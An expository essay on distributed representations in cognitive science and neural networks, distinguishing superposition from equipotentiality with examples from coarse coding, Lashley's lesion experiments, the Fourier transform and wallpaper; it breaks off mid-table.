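# Superposition and equipotentiality: two independent ways a representation can be distributed

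## What does it mean for a representation to be distributed?

A distributed representation encodes each thing using many components together. It is usually contrasted with a local representation, which reserves a separate component for each thing. Both terms are used in cognitive science, neuroscience and research on artificial neural networks. The standard example of a local representation is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that is active only when a person sees their grandmother. In a distributed representation, recognising her takes a pattern of activity across many neurons, most of which also take part in recognising other people.

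Researchers have never fully agreed on what "distributed" means. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, described traditional theories of memory as divided between two extremes, one neuron per concept and a "fully distributed, holographic alternative", which suggests a single scale. Burton (2000), in *The many ways to distribute distributed representations*, argued that a representation can be distributed in very many ways, so general statements about how well such models work have little value. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, called the two terms a poor taxonomy of neural codes.

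Two of those many ways are especially easy to confuse, because both spread information across a representation's parts. A representation can be distributed because each part helps to encode many things, which is superposition, or because each part encodes everything on its own, which is equipotentiality.

### Vehicles, contents, parts and items

Suppose a harbour office uses a row of lamps to report whether there is rain, wind or frost. The row of lamps is the *vehicle*, the thing that does the representing. The *content* is everything the vehicle represents, which here is the whole weather report. Each fact in the report is an *item*, and each lamp is a *part*.

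What we count as a part or an item is a choice. One could divide the same row into a left half and a right half, or describe the same weather as a single item with eight possible values. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, show why this choice matters using a well-known model of reading. The model has a layer of letter units, one for each letter in each position, and above it a layer with one unit per word. The word *time* activates four letter units, each of which also responds to other words with the same letter in the same position. The letter layer is therefore local relative to letters and distributed relative to words. The units are the same under both descriptions, so whether a code is distributed depends on what it is a code for.

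A *local representation* gives each item its own part, used for nothing else, as when three lamps each represent one fact. An *extended representation* uses several parts for one item, whether or not other items share those parts. Using three lamps for each fact, nine in all, makes the representation extended, and one burnt-out bulb no longer makes a fact unreadable.

People often call a representation "distributed" when they mean only that it is extended, or spread over many units. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a page from an online textbook, attributes the damage resistance of neural networks to extension, since losing one unit among many does little harm. The same page also notes that, on some theories, a mental image is spread over a region of the cortex, much as a picture is spread over a sheet of paper. Such an image is extended, but it would be odd to call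 it distributed in the sense used by connectionists (researchers who model the mind as a network of simple units), so extension alone is too broad a definition.

### The 1986 definition

The standard definition comes from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*. It contrasts a local scheme, which uses one computing element for each entity, with a distributed scheme, in which a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity and "each computing element is involved in representing many different entities". Plaut and McClelland put it more briefly, saying that local codes relate entities to units one-to-one and distributed codes relate them many-to-many.

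The definition makes two claims, that each entity is represented by many units and that each unit helps represent many entities. A code can satisfy either claim without the other. The row of nine lamps satisfies only the first, because it uses three lamps for each fact but no lamp for more than one fact. A single lamp that can show eight colours, one for each combination of rain, wind and frost, satisfies only the second, because it represents all three facts without using more than one lamp for any of them.

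Neither half of the definition requires equipotentiality. A unit only has to take part in representing an entity, which is a much weaker condition than representing the whole entity.

One technique from the chapter, *coarse coding*, makes the difference vivid. Suppose a set of on-off units has to record the position of a dot on a plane. The local solution cuts the plane into small separate zones and assigns a unit to each. Coarse coding uses large circular zones that overlap, so that any dot falls inside many of them at once and each unit responds to dots in many positions. It sounds sloppier, and Hinton and colleagues show that it is far more precise. The argument counts borders. As the dot moves along a straight line, the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, so accuracy depends on how many zones the line cuts. A line cuts every zone whose centre lies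 within one radius of it. In the plane that number grows with the number of zones $n$ and with their radius $r$, and in a space of $k$ dimensions the accuracy $a$ follows

$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}.$$

For a feature with six parameters, such as the position and orientation of an edge in three-dimensional space, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by $2^5 = 32$. The local code is much less accurate, and its accuracy grows only as the $k$th root of the number of units, where $k$ is the number of parameters.

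But a single active unit in a coarse code shows only that the dot is somewhere in that unit's zone, which is a large circle. The overlap of all the active units' zones locates the dot more precisely. Enlarging the zones makes the whole set of units more informative about the dot's position, even though each unit becomes less informative.

### Items that take turns and items held at once

"Many entities per unit" is itself ambiguous. A unit in a network can help represent many entities one at a time or several at once, and the consequences differ.

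Hinton and colleagues point out that in the simplest distributed scheme, "chimpanzee" and "onion" are alternative patterns over the same units. A network can represent either one, but it has trouble representing both together, which it must do to record that chimpanzees like onions. Their solution is to give the liker and the liked separate groups of units, so that both patterns can be active at once. A similar problem arises if one group of units records a dot's horizontal position and another its vertical position. Two dots then switch on two units in each group, and the pattern doesn't determine which horizontal value goes with which vertical one. Coarse coding has a milder form of this problem. It works when the dots are sparse but fails when many of them crowd into the same zones.

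In cases like these, the entities are represented at different times, so a unit may play a role in a thousand patterns over a week but help represent only one entity at any given moment.

Each connection between units has a strength, or weight, and the weights of a trained network simultaneously hold everything the network has stored. Hinton and colleagues write that patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere", but the network can re-create them because each weight helps store many patterns.

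The fullest early account of this kind of memory came a year earlier, in McClelland and Rumelhart's (1985) *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*. In their model, the memory trace of an event is a set of small changes to all the weights in a module. Each trace spreads over many connections, and each connection takes part in many traces. The model combines traces at storage, so the memory contains only a composite, whereas rival models of the time kept a separate record of every experience and combined the records at recall. McClelland and Rumelhart wanted to explain how people can learn the general character of a category and still remember some particular members.

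A toy network shows how individual patterns can be recovered from weights that combine them. The network has four units, each of which can be + or −, and stores two patterns, A (+ + − −) and B (+ − + −). The weight between two units starts at 0, and each pattern adds 1 if the units have the same sign or subtracts 1 if they have opposite signs. Units 1 and 4 have opposite signs in both patterns, as do units 2 and 3, so each of these pairs has a weight of −2. The other four pairs have the same sign in one pattern and opposite signs in the other, so their weights are 0. To recover a pattern, we set units 1 and 2 and let each remaining unit take the sign of the sum of its inputs, where each input is a unit's value times the connecting weight. If units 1 and 2 are set to (+ +), units 3 and 4 both become −, which completes pattern A. If units 1 and 2 are set to (+ −), the same weights complete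 pattern B.

(McClelland and Rumelhart's own learning rule is subtler. It changes each weight in proportion to the gap between the signal that a unit gets from outside the module and the signal that the other units already supply. The principle of adding traces together is the same.)

Both patterns contributed to every weight in the toy network, including the weights that ended at zero. The weight between units 1 and 2, for example, would be +1 if the network had stored only A. But no single weight is nearly enough to specify either pattern. The −2 between units 1 and 4 shows that those two units have opposite signs, but it gives no information about units 2 and 3.

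This kind of sharing causes interference between memories. Hinton and colleagues explain that the interference need not be disastrous, because if each new memory changes many weights very slightly, the changes add up in favour of the intended pattern, while their effects on unrelated patterns mostly cancel. Interference still limits how much can be stored. The Hopfield network, a standard model of this type, can hold fewer than a fifth as many distinct memories as it has units.

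The distinction between representing items in turn and representing them at once also matters for more recent usage. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses examples devised by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe to compare ways on-off neurons might represent coloured shapes. With one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, the network can represent a red circle and a blue square together by switching on both neurons. A "dense" code represents sixteen coloured shapes with only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have sixteen joint states. But each state stands for a single object, so none is left to represent a pair. Olah describes the dense code as maximal superposition, although it can represent only one of the sixteen objects at a time.

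He also divides distributed representations differently, into superposition and what he calls composition, in which the code for an object combines the codes of independent features such as *red* and *square*. His scheme does not include equipotentiality.

In the definitions below, an item is a component of the content that the vehicle has at a given time, so only things represented at the same time count as separate items. Alternatives that take turns are different values of one item. What counts as an item depends partly on how we describe the content, and a different description can reverse how a code is classified. For example, the dense code can be described as representing two items at once, a colour and a shape. If two of its neurons encode the colour and the other two encode the shape, the items share no neurons. If the sixteen states are assigned to the sixteen objects at random,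 almost every neuron will depend on both colour and shape.

### Lashley's rats

The word "equipotentiality" is older than these models and entered the study of memory through Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Lashley, an American psychologist, wanted to find out where in the cerebral cortex a learned habit resides. He trained rats on mazes and other tasks and destroyed measured amounts of their cortex, before the training in some experiments and after it in others.

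In his best-known experiments, published in 1929, Lashley used mazes with one, three and eight blind alleys. Lashley and Wiley later collected the results in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*. The correlation between lesion size and a rat's difficulty in learning was 0.30 for the maze with one blind alley, 0.65 for the maze with three and 0.86 for the maze with eight. Lesions also impaired learning more in the harder mazes. The difficulty of the three mazes was in the ratio 1 to 2.2 to 6.5 for intact rats and 1 to 3.5 to 20.6 for rats with lesions.

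Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that in some experiments the loss of memory was proportional to the extent of the brain injury and, "within wide limits, independent of the location of the injury". He concluded that memory belongs to the total mass of tissue and not to individual cells. He used two terms for his findings, both described in W. W. Norton's textbook history *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*. *Equipotentiality* was the apparent capacity of any intact part of a functional brain area to carry out functions lost when other parts were destroyed. *Mass action* was the principle that efficiency in a complex function falls in proportion to the extent of the damage.

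Lashley's equipotentiality is a claim about what tissue can do, and it is looser than the sense used here, in which each part alone encodes the whole content. If every region of the rats' cortex had held a complete copy of the maze habit, and any one copy were enough to run the maze, removing a third of the cortex should not have impaired the animals. Lashley found that it impaired them considerably, an effect he called mass action. His results therefore point at most to a weaker property, that any large portion of the tissue preserves the whole habit imperfectly.

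Even that may read too much into Lashley's results, because losses that grow with the size of a lesion, wherever it is, would also occur if the habit consisted of many separate local pieces scattered evenly over the cortex. Lashley acknowledged that the cells specialised for a habit might be "widely and uniformly scattered", or that there might be no specialised cells. Later psychologists have built on the scattered reading. W. W. Norton points out that a rat in a maze learns from touch, smell, hearing and sight, so one habit may rest on many connections in many places, and a bigger lesion removes more of them. Norton also suggests on the same page that the brain stores each memory several times over, which would by itself make the code extended.

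The claim that location makes no difference has also lost support, and some of the doubts came from Lashley himself. Lashley and Wiley warned that the 1929 comparison of cortical areas had used few animals, that the groups had departed from equality by 13 per cent on average, and that overlap between the areas may have evened out the results. Their summary of earlier work also includes tasks for which lesion size was unrelated to performance. For pattern vision, the relation looked closer to all-or-nothing, with performance depending on one critical area.

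Four decades later, Thomas and Weir (1975), in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, returned to Lashley's Maze III, the task that had seemed to support his principles most strongly. They trained 22 rats until each could make ten runs in a row without an error, then removed a small piece of cortex from one of three places, or performed a sham operation, and tested the animals again ten days later. Rats with damage to the parietal area (towards the back of the cortex) or to the medial frontal area made significantly more errors than before. Rats with damage at the frontal pole did no worse than the sham-operated ones. The parietal lesions took only 5 to 10 per cent of the cortex and the frontal-pole lesions were of comparable size, so the difference was due to the location of the damage. The groups were small, with five or six animals each, but the result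 confirmed a prediction that Thomas had drawn from Lashley's own data.

According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), Lashley's considered view in 1950 was the more modest one that memories are distributed *within* functional areas of the cortex. Equipotentiality was poorly supported as a general claim about brains, but it can still describe a possible code, and that description does not depend on Lashley's results in rats.

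### Van Gelder's inventory

The philosopher Tim van Gelder did the most to sort out these notions. In his doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), he observed that nobody had given a general, systematic account of what distribution is. His survey *What is the 'D' in 'PDP'* (1991) went through the meanings then in use. (PDP stands for "parallel distributed processing", the connectionists' name for their programme.) According to LibreTexts, he distinguished merely extended codes, coarse codes and superposed codes, in which different contents use the same resources. A 1999 encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, treats equipotentiality under its own heading, separately from the familiar case in which one set of weights represents many associations between inputs and outputs. Van Gelder took superposition to be the essence of distribution, but one can accept his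 list without agreeing with him about that.

He notes that superposition comes in degrees, since a given resource may serve all of the contents or only some of them, and that its degree depends on how one defines and measures the resources.

### Formal definitions

Let an encoder map items $X = (X_1, \dots, X_m)$ to parts $R_1, \dots, R_n$. Part $j$ is *involved* in item $i$ if changing $X_i$ alone can change $R_j$.

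We can illustrate the definition by rewiring the harbour lamps. The three lamps still represent three facts, but now lamp 1 is on when exactly one of rain and wind holds, lamp 2 when exactly one of wind and frost holds, and lamp 3 when an odd number of the three facts hold. The involvements are as follows.

| | Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 | Lamp 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | yes | no | yes |
| Wind | yes | yes | yes |
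| Frost | no | yes | yes |

The code loses no information. It is raining exactly when only one of lamps 2 and 3 is on, it is freezing exactly when only one of lamps 1 and 3 is on, and it is windy exactly when an odd number of lamps are on.

The number of yeses in a row is the number of parts that an item uses, and a code is extended when rows have more than one yes. The number of yeses in a column is the number of items that a part serves. *Superposition* means that columns have more than one yes. It is full when every part is involved in every item, and partial when parts are involved in several items but not all. The rewired lamps are therefore partly superposed. The 1986 definition requires more than one yes in both rows and columns.

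*Equipotentiality* is a condition on recovery, requiring that each $R_j$ alone be enough to work out the whole of $X$. The rewired lamps are far from meeting this condition. Even lamp 3, which depends on all three facts, leaves four of the eight possible weather reports open when it is lit. Involvement requires only that an item make some difference to a part, whereas recovery requires the part to have a different state for each possible content.

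Few codes meet this strict standard, and a graded version is often more useful. Suppose we keep a share $s$ of the parts, discard the rest, and recover each item as accurately as the remaining parts allow. Let $E(s)$ be the error on the worst-recovered item for the worst choice of parts, on a scale where 0 is perfect recovery and 1 is no better than guessing without any parts. $E(s)$ never rises as $s$ grows, because extra parts cannot make the best possible reconstruction worse. Strict equipotentiality means that $E$ is already 0 with a single part. *Graded equipotentiality* means that $E$ falls well before $s$ reaches 1, so any sufficiently large share of the parts recovers the whole content, and a larger share recovers it more accurately. What counts as sufficiently large is a matter of judgement, so a claim of graded equipotentiality is not very informative without a number.

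If rain, wind and frost vary independently, the plain three-lamp code has an error of 1 until all the lamps are present, and so does the rewired code, despite its sharing. In the nine-lamp code, any seven lamps give the full report, because removing two still leaves at least one lamp for every fact. Removing three may take away all the lamps for rain, so simple copying protects only against small losses.

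It also matters to measure the error on the worst item rather than the average error. Half of a photograph preserves some points perfectly and others not at all, while an evenly blurred copy preserves every point imperfectly. The average error could be the same in both cases, though only the blurred copy still shows the whole scene. A rat's error score in a maze is also an aggregate, which is one reason Lashley could not tell from his data whether a habit was preserved imperfectly everywhere or had pieces missing.

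Under these definitions, strict equipotentiality implies superposition if the code has a single division into parts and more than one item, and the items can vary one at a time. If $R_j$ alone fixes the whole of $X$, no item can change while $R_j$ stays the same, so part $j$ is involved in every item. For example, if the harbour office has three lamps that each show all eight colours, the code is both equipotential and fully superposed. Graded equipotentiality does not imply superposition, as the nine-lamp example shows. In a strict example without superposition, the content has to be treated as a single item, or else parts have to be counted at two scales, a fine one for sharing and a coarse one for recovery.

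Wallpaper is equipotential but not superposed, provided the parts considered are large enough to hold a full repeat of the motif. Each repeat contains the whole design, but each spot of ink records only one point of the motif. An ordinary photograph has neither property, because a spot on the print records one point of the scene and a corner of the print shows one corner of it. The Fourier transform of a picture describes it as a sum of waves. It is superposed but not equipotential, because the strength of each wave depends on every point of the picture but does not determine the picture. A hologram that stores several scenes has both properties, though its equipotentiality is a matter of degree. It uses the same regions of the plate for all the scenes, and a fair-sized fragment gives back every scene with less detail.

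| | Not equipotential | Equipotential |
|---|---|---|
| **Not superposed** | Ordinary photograph | Wallpaper |
| **Superposed** | Fourier transform of a picture | Hologram storing several scenes |

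## Why can every part depend on the whole without carrying it?

A restaurant bill for £60 depends on everything the table ordered. If any one dish had cost a pound more, the total would have been £61. But nobody could tell from the total what the table had ordered, because many different meals come to £60.

A code made up entirely of totals like this would be superposed but not equipotential, because every part would depend on every item and no part would be enough to recover them all. The Fourier transform is such a code. Each part is a weighted total of the whole signal, and the weights differ from part to part so that the totals together determine the signal exactly.

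### How the transform works

The *discrete Fourier transform* rewrites a list of measurements, called *samples*, as a sum of waves. The samples might be the temperature every six hours or the brightness along one row of a picture. The transform turns $N$ samples into $N$ numbers, called *coefficients*, each of which gives the strength and timing of one wave. The first wave is flat, the second completes one cycle over the length of the list, the third completes two, and so on.

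If the samples are $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{N-1}$, coefficient $k$ is

$$c_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}.$$

We can picture the exponential as an arrow of length 1 that starts pointing right and turns clockwise by $k/N$ of a full circle with each step along the list. To find $c_k$, we scale the arrow at each step by that step's sample and lay the scaled arrows end to end. If the signal rises and falls in time with the turning, the scaled arrows tend to point the same way and their sum is long. Otherwise they mostly cancel. The result is a complex number $a + bi$, the point $a$ units to the right of the start and $b$ units up.

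With four samples, every turn is a multiple of a quarter circle, so the only weights are $1$, $-i$, $-1$ and $i$ (right, down, left and up). For the signal (1, 2, 3, 4), the sums are as follows.

| Coefficient | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_0$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $10$ |
| $c_1$ | $1$ | $-i$ | $-1$ | $i$ | $-2+2i$ |
| $c_2$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $-2$ |
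| $c_3$ | $1$ | $i$ | $-1$ | $-i$ | $-2-2i$ |

None of the weights is zero, so every coefficient depends on every sample. If we change the third sample from 3 to 4, for example, the coefficients become $11$, $-3+2i$, $-1$ and $-3-2i$, each a distance of 1 from its previous value. Changing any other sample by 1 would also move every coefficient by 1. If the samples are the items and the coefficients are the parts, every part helps represent every item, so the superposition is full.

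The transform also loses nothing. To get the samples back, we turn the arrows the other way and divide by $N$:

$$x_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c_k\, e^{2\pi i k n/N}.$$

For the first sample, no arrow turns, so $x_0$ is a quarter of the sum of the coefficients. The two imaginary parts cancel, leaving $(10-2-2-2)/4 = 1$.

### What one coefficient determines

The first coefficient, 10, is the sum of the samples. Many signals share it, including (4, 3, 2, 1) and (10, 0, 0, 0). The remaining coefficients record comparisons between samples, and each of these is also consistent with many signals. If each sample is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 10,000 possible signals.

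| Coefficient | Value | What it establishes | Signals with this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_0$ | $10$ | The samples add up to 10 | 282 |
| $c_1$ | $-2+2i$ | The third sample is 2 more than the first, and the fourth is 2 more than the second | 64 |
| $c_2$ | $-2$ | The second and fourth samples add up to 2 more than the first and third | 633 |
| $c_3$ | $-2-2i$ | The same as $c_1$ | 64 |

(The last row repeats the second because $c_3$ is always the mirror image of $c_1$ when the samples are ordinary real numbers. If the samples could be any real numbers at all, every count in the last column would be infinite.)

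Each of these coefficients gives us a definite fact about the whole signal, so a single part of a superposed code can be meaningful on its own. But we need several of these facts to determine the signal. The first two coefficients leave four candidates, (0, 3, 2, 5), (1, 2, 3, 4), (2, 1, 4, 3) and (3, 0, 5, 2), and $c_2$ then determines which one is correct.

### Losing a coefficient and losing a sample

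Suppose we lose the third coefficient, $c_2$, and replace it with zero. Its wave contributed $-0.5$, $+0.5$, $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ to the four samples. Without it, the inverse formula gives (1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5), so every sample is wrong by 0.5.

If we instead delete the third sample of the original list, we have (1, 2, ?, 4). The other three samples are intact, but we can learn nothing about the missing value from them unless we already know something about the signal, such as that it rises steadily.

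Damage that is spread evenly can still be large. Setting $c_k$ to zero moves each sample by $|c_k|/N$, which is large if the missing wave was strong. Losing $c_0$, for example, turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5), so every sample is wrong by 2.5.

A few missing coefficients blur the signal without cutting a hole in it, but whether the transform has graded equipotentiality depends on the signals. If the samples vary independently around zero, all by similar amounts, and we keep a share $s$ of the coefficients, then the average squared error of each sample is at most $1-s$, whichever coefficients we keep. Here 1 is the error of guessing without any coefficients. Half the coefficients are therefore enough to halve the squared error of every sample. Averaged over the whole signal, this is no better than keeping half of the original samples, but the transform spreads the error equally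 over every sample.

The result is worse for pictures, because a few slow waves account for most of the contrast in a typical photograph. The coefficients are therefore far from interchangeable. If the coefficients for those waves are missing, the rest show little more than edges. For the worst choice of parts, the error stays close to 1 until almost every coefficient is present, which is why the Fourier transform of a picture is in the "not equipotential" column.

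### Dependence without recovery

A single pair of signals can show that a part depends on an item, or that it doesn't carry the whole content. Changing (1, 2, 3, 4) to (1, 2, 4, 4) moves the first coefficient from 10 to 11, so it depends on the third sample. But (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1) both give 10, which is enough to rule out complete recovery from that coefficient, however many other pairs of signals it separates.

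Each part therefore depends on the whole, but the whole need not be recoverable from any one part. This asymmetry is not specific to waves, since the third of the rewired harbour lamps had it too. The Fourier transform is a clearer example because each of its parts depends equally on every item.

If the samples can take any values, every coefficient has collisions, because we can always raise some samples and adjust others to keep the weighted total the same. For example, adding 5 to both the first and third samples leaves $c_1$ unchanged.

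### Which list is the superposed one?

An obvious objection is that the inverse transform has almost the same form as the original, differing only by a change of sign and a division by $N$. None of its weights is zero either, so every sample depends on every coefficient. For example, adding 4 to $c_2$ raises the first and third samples by 1 and lowers the second and fourth by 1. If we count the waves as the items, the original signal is fully superposed, with the samples as its parts, and the list of coefficients is a local representation with one part for each wave.

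Whether a representation is superposed or local depends on what you want to read from it. Suppose a microphone records three flutes, each holding a different note. Every air pressure reading combines all three notes, while each note has a small group of Fourier coefficients more or less to itself. Someone identifying the notes would therefore call the recording superposed and the coefficients local. An engineer removing a click from the same recording would reverse those labels, because the click occupies one or two samples but affects every coefficient.

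Superposition therefore depends on the choice of items. In the reading model from the previous section, for example, the letter units are local for letters and distributed for words. *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* makes the general point that almost all representations have both distributed and localist aspects, depending on which properties of the data one considers.

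According to the same paper, the choice matters because a feature with a local representation is very efficient to detect in noisy data, while a distributed code needs more neurons to do as well. For example, suppose a wave adds or subtracts 1 at each of 100 samples, and each sample also contains random noise of about the same size. No single sample gives much evidence of the wave. If we combine all 100 with the right signs, the wave adds up to 100 and the noise only to about 10, because much of the noise cancels. A code that put all of the wave's power into one part would have a value of 10 there against noise of about 1. The ratio is the same, but we need to read only one part instead of a hundred.

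Relativity creates a problem for anyone who wants superposition to sort representations into kinds once and for all. For almost any code, we can contrive a description under which it is superposed. Even the plain harbour lamps, with one lamp each for rain, wind and frost, become partly superposed if we describe the weather by the three facts that the rewired lamps display, such as whether exactly one of rain and wind holds. The rain lamp then depends on two of those facts. Conversely, if we take the states of the parts themselves as the items, any code whose parts can vary independently becomes local.

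In a passage quoted by LibreTexts, van Gelder was confident that very many kinds of representation are not superposed. His thesis, *Distributed Representation*, also argues that distributed schemes are essentially incompatible with imagistic ones, which represent as pictures do. Both claims depend on a fixed description of the content. A row of brightness values is about as picture-like as a code can be, yet it is fully superposed as a representation of waves. In practice, what the code is used for usually settles the description. People use a camera to record the brightness at each point, so it is natural to count points as the items, but they could use the same row of numbers to measure the spacing of stripes on a shirt.

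Superposition still doesn't entail equipotentiality, because one code that has the first property and lacks the second under a single description is enough to refute the entailment. With samples as items and coefficients as parts, the superposition is full, but no single coefficient determines the signal. Swapping the roles gives a second counterexample, because the superposition is still full and no single sample determines the signal. For example, a first sample of 1 leaves the other three completely open.

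Strict equipotentiality also doesn't depend on the items in the way that superposition does. If one part were enough to work out all the samples, it would be enough to work out all the waves, because each list determines the other. Changing the description of the content can create superposition or remove it, but it cannot put the whole content into a part that lacked it. (The graded version is less robust, because it measures the error on the worst-recovered item, and that can change with the description.)

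### When one coefficient is enough

Whether a representation is equipotential can depend on the range of possible contents. The number 1234 is a weighted total of the samples 1, 2, 3 and 4, with weights of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. It depends on all four samples, yet anyone can read each sample from its digits. This works only because every sample is a single digit. If samples could be as large as 10, then (0, 0, 0, 10) and (0, 0, 1, 0) would both give 10, and the total would no longer be enough to recover the samples.

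The Fourier transform behaves in a similar way. Suppose a signal has five samples, numbered 0 to 4, and we know in advance that one of them is 1 and the rest are 0. The only question is where this spike is. All but one of the terms in the sum are then zero, and for a spike at position $p$,

$$c_k = e^{-2\pi i k p/5}.$$

This is a single arrow of length 1, turned clockwise by $kp$ fifths of a circle. Its direction, measured anticlockwise from the right, is as follows.

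| Spike at | $c_0$ | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | $c_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 1 | 0° | 288° | 216° | 144° | 72° |
| 2 | 0° | 216° | 72° | 288° | 144° |
| 3 | 0° | 144° | 288° | 72° | 216° |
| 4 | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |

For a spike at position 3, $c_1$ points at 144°, which is the number $-0.81+0.59i$. No other position gives that value, so $c_1$ alone is enough to reconstruct the signal (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The same is true of $c_2$, $c_3$ and $c_4$, because no angle appears twice in any of their columns. Only $c_0$ is useless, since the samples add up to 1 wherever the spike is. (Small neural networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face represent each number by angles much like these.)

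Using five positions matters. With four positions, $c_2$ is 1 for a spike at 0 or 2 and −1 for a spike at 1 or 3, so it shows only whether the position is even or odd. In general, $c_k$ identifies the position if $k$ and $N$ have no common factor greater than 1. When $N$ is prime, this holds for every coefficient except $c_0$.

The formula for the transform is the same as before, but now we know, before looking at any coefficient, that one of the five samples is 1 and the others are 0. The coefficient only has to determine which sample is the 1. So a claim that a part carries the whole content is incomplete unless it specifies which contents were possible.

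Narrowing the range also means the code is no longer superposed, because its parts now have only one item to represent. The samples can no longer vary one at a time, since moving the spike changes two of them at once. The only item left is the spike's position, which has five possible values. Four coefficients each carry that item in full, so the code is still extended, and it is equipotential if we leave out $c_0$.

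We can restore several independent items by letting each of the five samples be either 0 or 1, which allows 32 signals, and $c_1$ still separates almost all of them. The five arrows, each pointing 72° away from the next, can cancel with whole-number lengths only if those lengths are all equal. So two different on-off signals can have the same $c_1$ only if they differ by the same amount at every sample, and the only such pair is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). If we exclude one of those two signals, then $c_1$, which depends on all five samples, also determines them.

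Identifying the signal from $c_1$ alone requires a more precise reading when more signals are possible. In the single-spike case, the closest two values of $c_1$ are about 1.18 apart. With all the on-off signals they are only about 0.38 apart, so a reading error a third as large is enough to confuse them. The gap becomes far smaller for longer signals. With 101 samples there are more than $10^{30}$ on-off signals, and their values of $c_1$ all lie within a circle with a radius of about 32, so some must be within $10^{-13}$ of each other. The coefficient still determines the signal in principle, but no physical instrument could read it accurately enough.

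An exact reading of $c_1$ is still enough to identify one spike of unknown positive height among five positions, because its direction gives the position and its length gives the height. It is not enough for two spikes whose heights can be positive or negative, because each of the ten possible pairs of positions can produce any observed value of $c_1$ with suitable heights.

Adding $c_2$ solves the problem. Since the samples are real numbers, $c_1$ and $c_2$ also give their mirror images, $c_4$ and $c_3$. Only the flat wave, $c_0$, is then missing, so we know the signal's shape but not its overall level. At least three of the five samples must be 0, and only one level makes that happen. If all five samples could be any real numbers, we couldn't work out the level this way and would need $c_0$ as well.

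## Why can every part carry the whole without superposition?

Wallpaper can be equipotential without superposition, the reverse of the Fourier transform. Suppose a mill prints a motif made up of a petal, either red or yellow, and a leaf, either plain or striped. The mill chooses one of the four possible motifs and prints it a hundred times across a sheet. If a fire destroys all but one repeat, a decorator can still tell which motif the sheet had, so the sheet is equipotential with the repeats as its parts. It isn't superposed, because the petal and the leaf occupy different patches of paper within each repeat. A stain on the leaf leaves the petal readable, and reprinting the petal in yellow doesn't change the leaf.

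If the motif repeats every 10 centimetres in both directions, any 10-centimetre square cut parallel to the edges of the printer's block contains every point of the motif exactly once, wherever the square is positioned. If the cut runs through the leaf, the leaf's right half is at the left edge of the scrap and its left half is at the right edge. A decorator who knows that the pattern repeats can put the halves together.

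However, no scrap shows how many times the motif repeated on the whole sheet, so the sheet is equipotential as a representation of its motif but not of its size.

### Backups and genomes

Copies of a text work in the same way. Van Gelder's 1991 survey, reissued in *Philosophy and Connectionist Theory* (2013), points out that medieval manuscripts were copied partly so that the text would survive if any one manuscript was lost, and that people who use word processors make copies for the same reason. Each copy contains the whole text, but within each copy the first and last chapters occupy different pages, or different bytes on a disk.

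Real copies fall short of this. Different scribes made different mistakes, so scholars can often reconstruct an original more accurately by comparing several manuscripts than by relying on any one of them. A backup made on Friday lacks the changes its owner makes on Monday. Compression can also undo the separation inside a copy. Many compression programs replace a repeated phrase with a pointer to an earlier occurrence, so some of the bytes that store chapter 1 also help store chapter 2.

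The genome is a biological example. Philosophers dispute whether a genome represents the body it helps to build, so the content here is just the DNA sequence a person inherits at conception. Most types of human cell contain all of it. Within each cell, different genes are in different places. For example, the gene that determines ABO blood group is on chromosome 9, and the gene for one of the two kinds of protein chain in adult haemoglobin is on chromosome 11.

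Nearly every type of cell in the body has the whole genome, but most individual cells don't, because mature red blood cells have no nucleus and make up most of the body's cells by number. Eggs and sperm have half of the genome, and some immune cells cut out and rejoin pieces of their own DNA as they develop. Even ordinary cells gradually acquire mutations. Genes aren't perfectly separate either, because some overlap and share a stretch of DNA. If we counted traits such as height as the items, instead of stretches of sequence, there would be far more sharing, since many genes affect several traits.

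### Are the petal and the leaf superposed after all?

If the parts of the wallpaper are whole repeats and the items are the petal and the leaf, changing either item changes every repeat. The sheet is then fully superposed, so it isn't an example of equipotentiality without superposition. Any strictly equipotential code with several independent items and a single division into parts is also fully superposed.

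When all four combinations are available, the petal and the leaf vary independently. One could reply that the motif is still a single item with four possible values, which leaves nothing for the parts to share, but it is hard to see why we should ignore that independence. Counting the motif as one item would make sense if the mill made only two motifs, a red petal with a plain leaf and a yellow petal with a striped leaf. Nobody could then change the petal without changing the leaf, so the two would be one choice. Applied more widely, the same reply would also rule out standard cases of superposition. We could treat all the samples of a signal as one item and conclude that its Fourier transform isn't superposed.

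We can give a better reply by keeping the two items and looking inside the parts. Litch (1996), in *Traditionalism and parallel distributed processing as qualitatively distinct models of the mind*, explains van Gelder's notion of superposition. On this account, representations are superposed if we cannot divide the units into non-overlapping groups, one for each content. The wallpaper fails this test because we can put all the petal patches in one group and all the leaf patches in another.

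Two ways of storing a pair of numbers, $a$ and $b$, show what this achieves. The first stores the pair twice, as $((a, b), (a, b))$, and the second stores the sum and the difference, as $(a+b,\ a-b)$. The table shows what happens to the two parts of each code when $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 3.

| | Pair stored twice | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | ((5, 3), (5, 3)) | (8, 2) |
| After changing $a$ to 6 | ((6, 3), (6, 3)) | (9, 3) |
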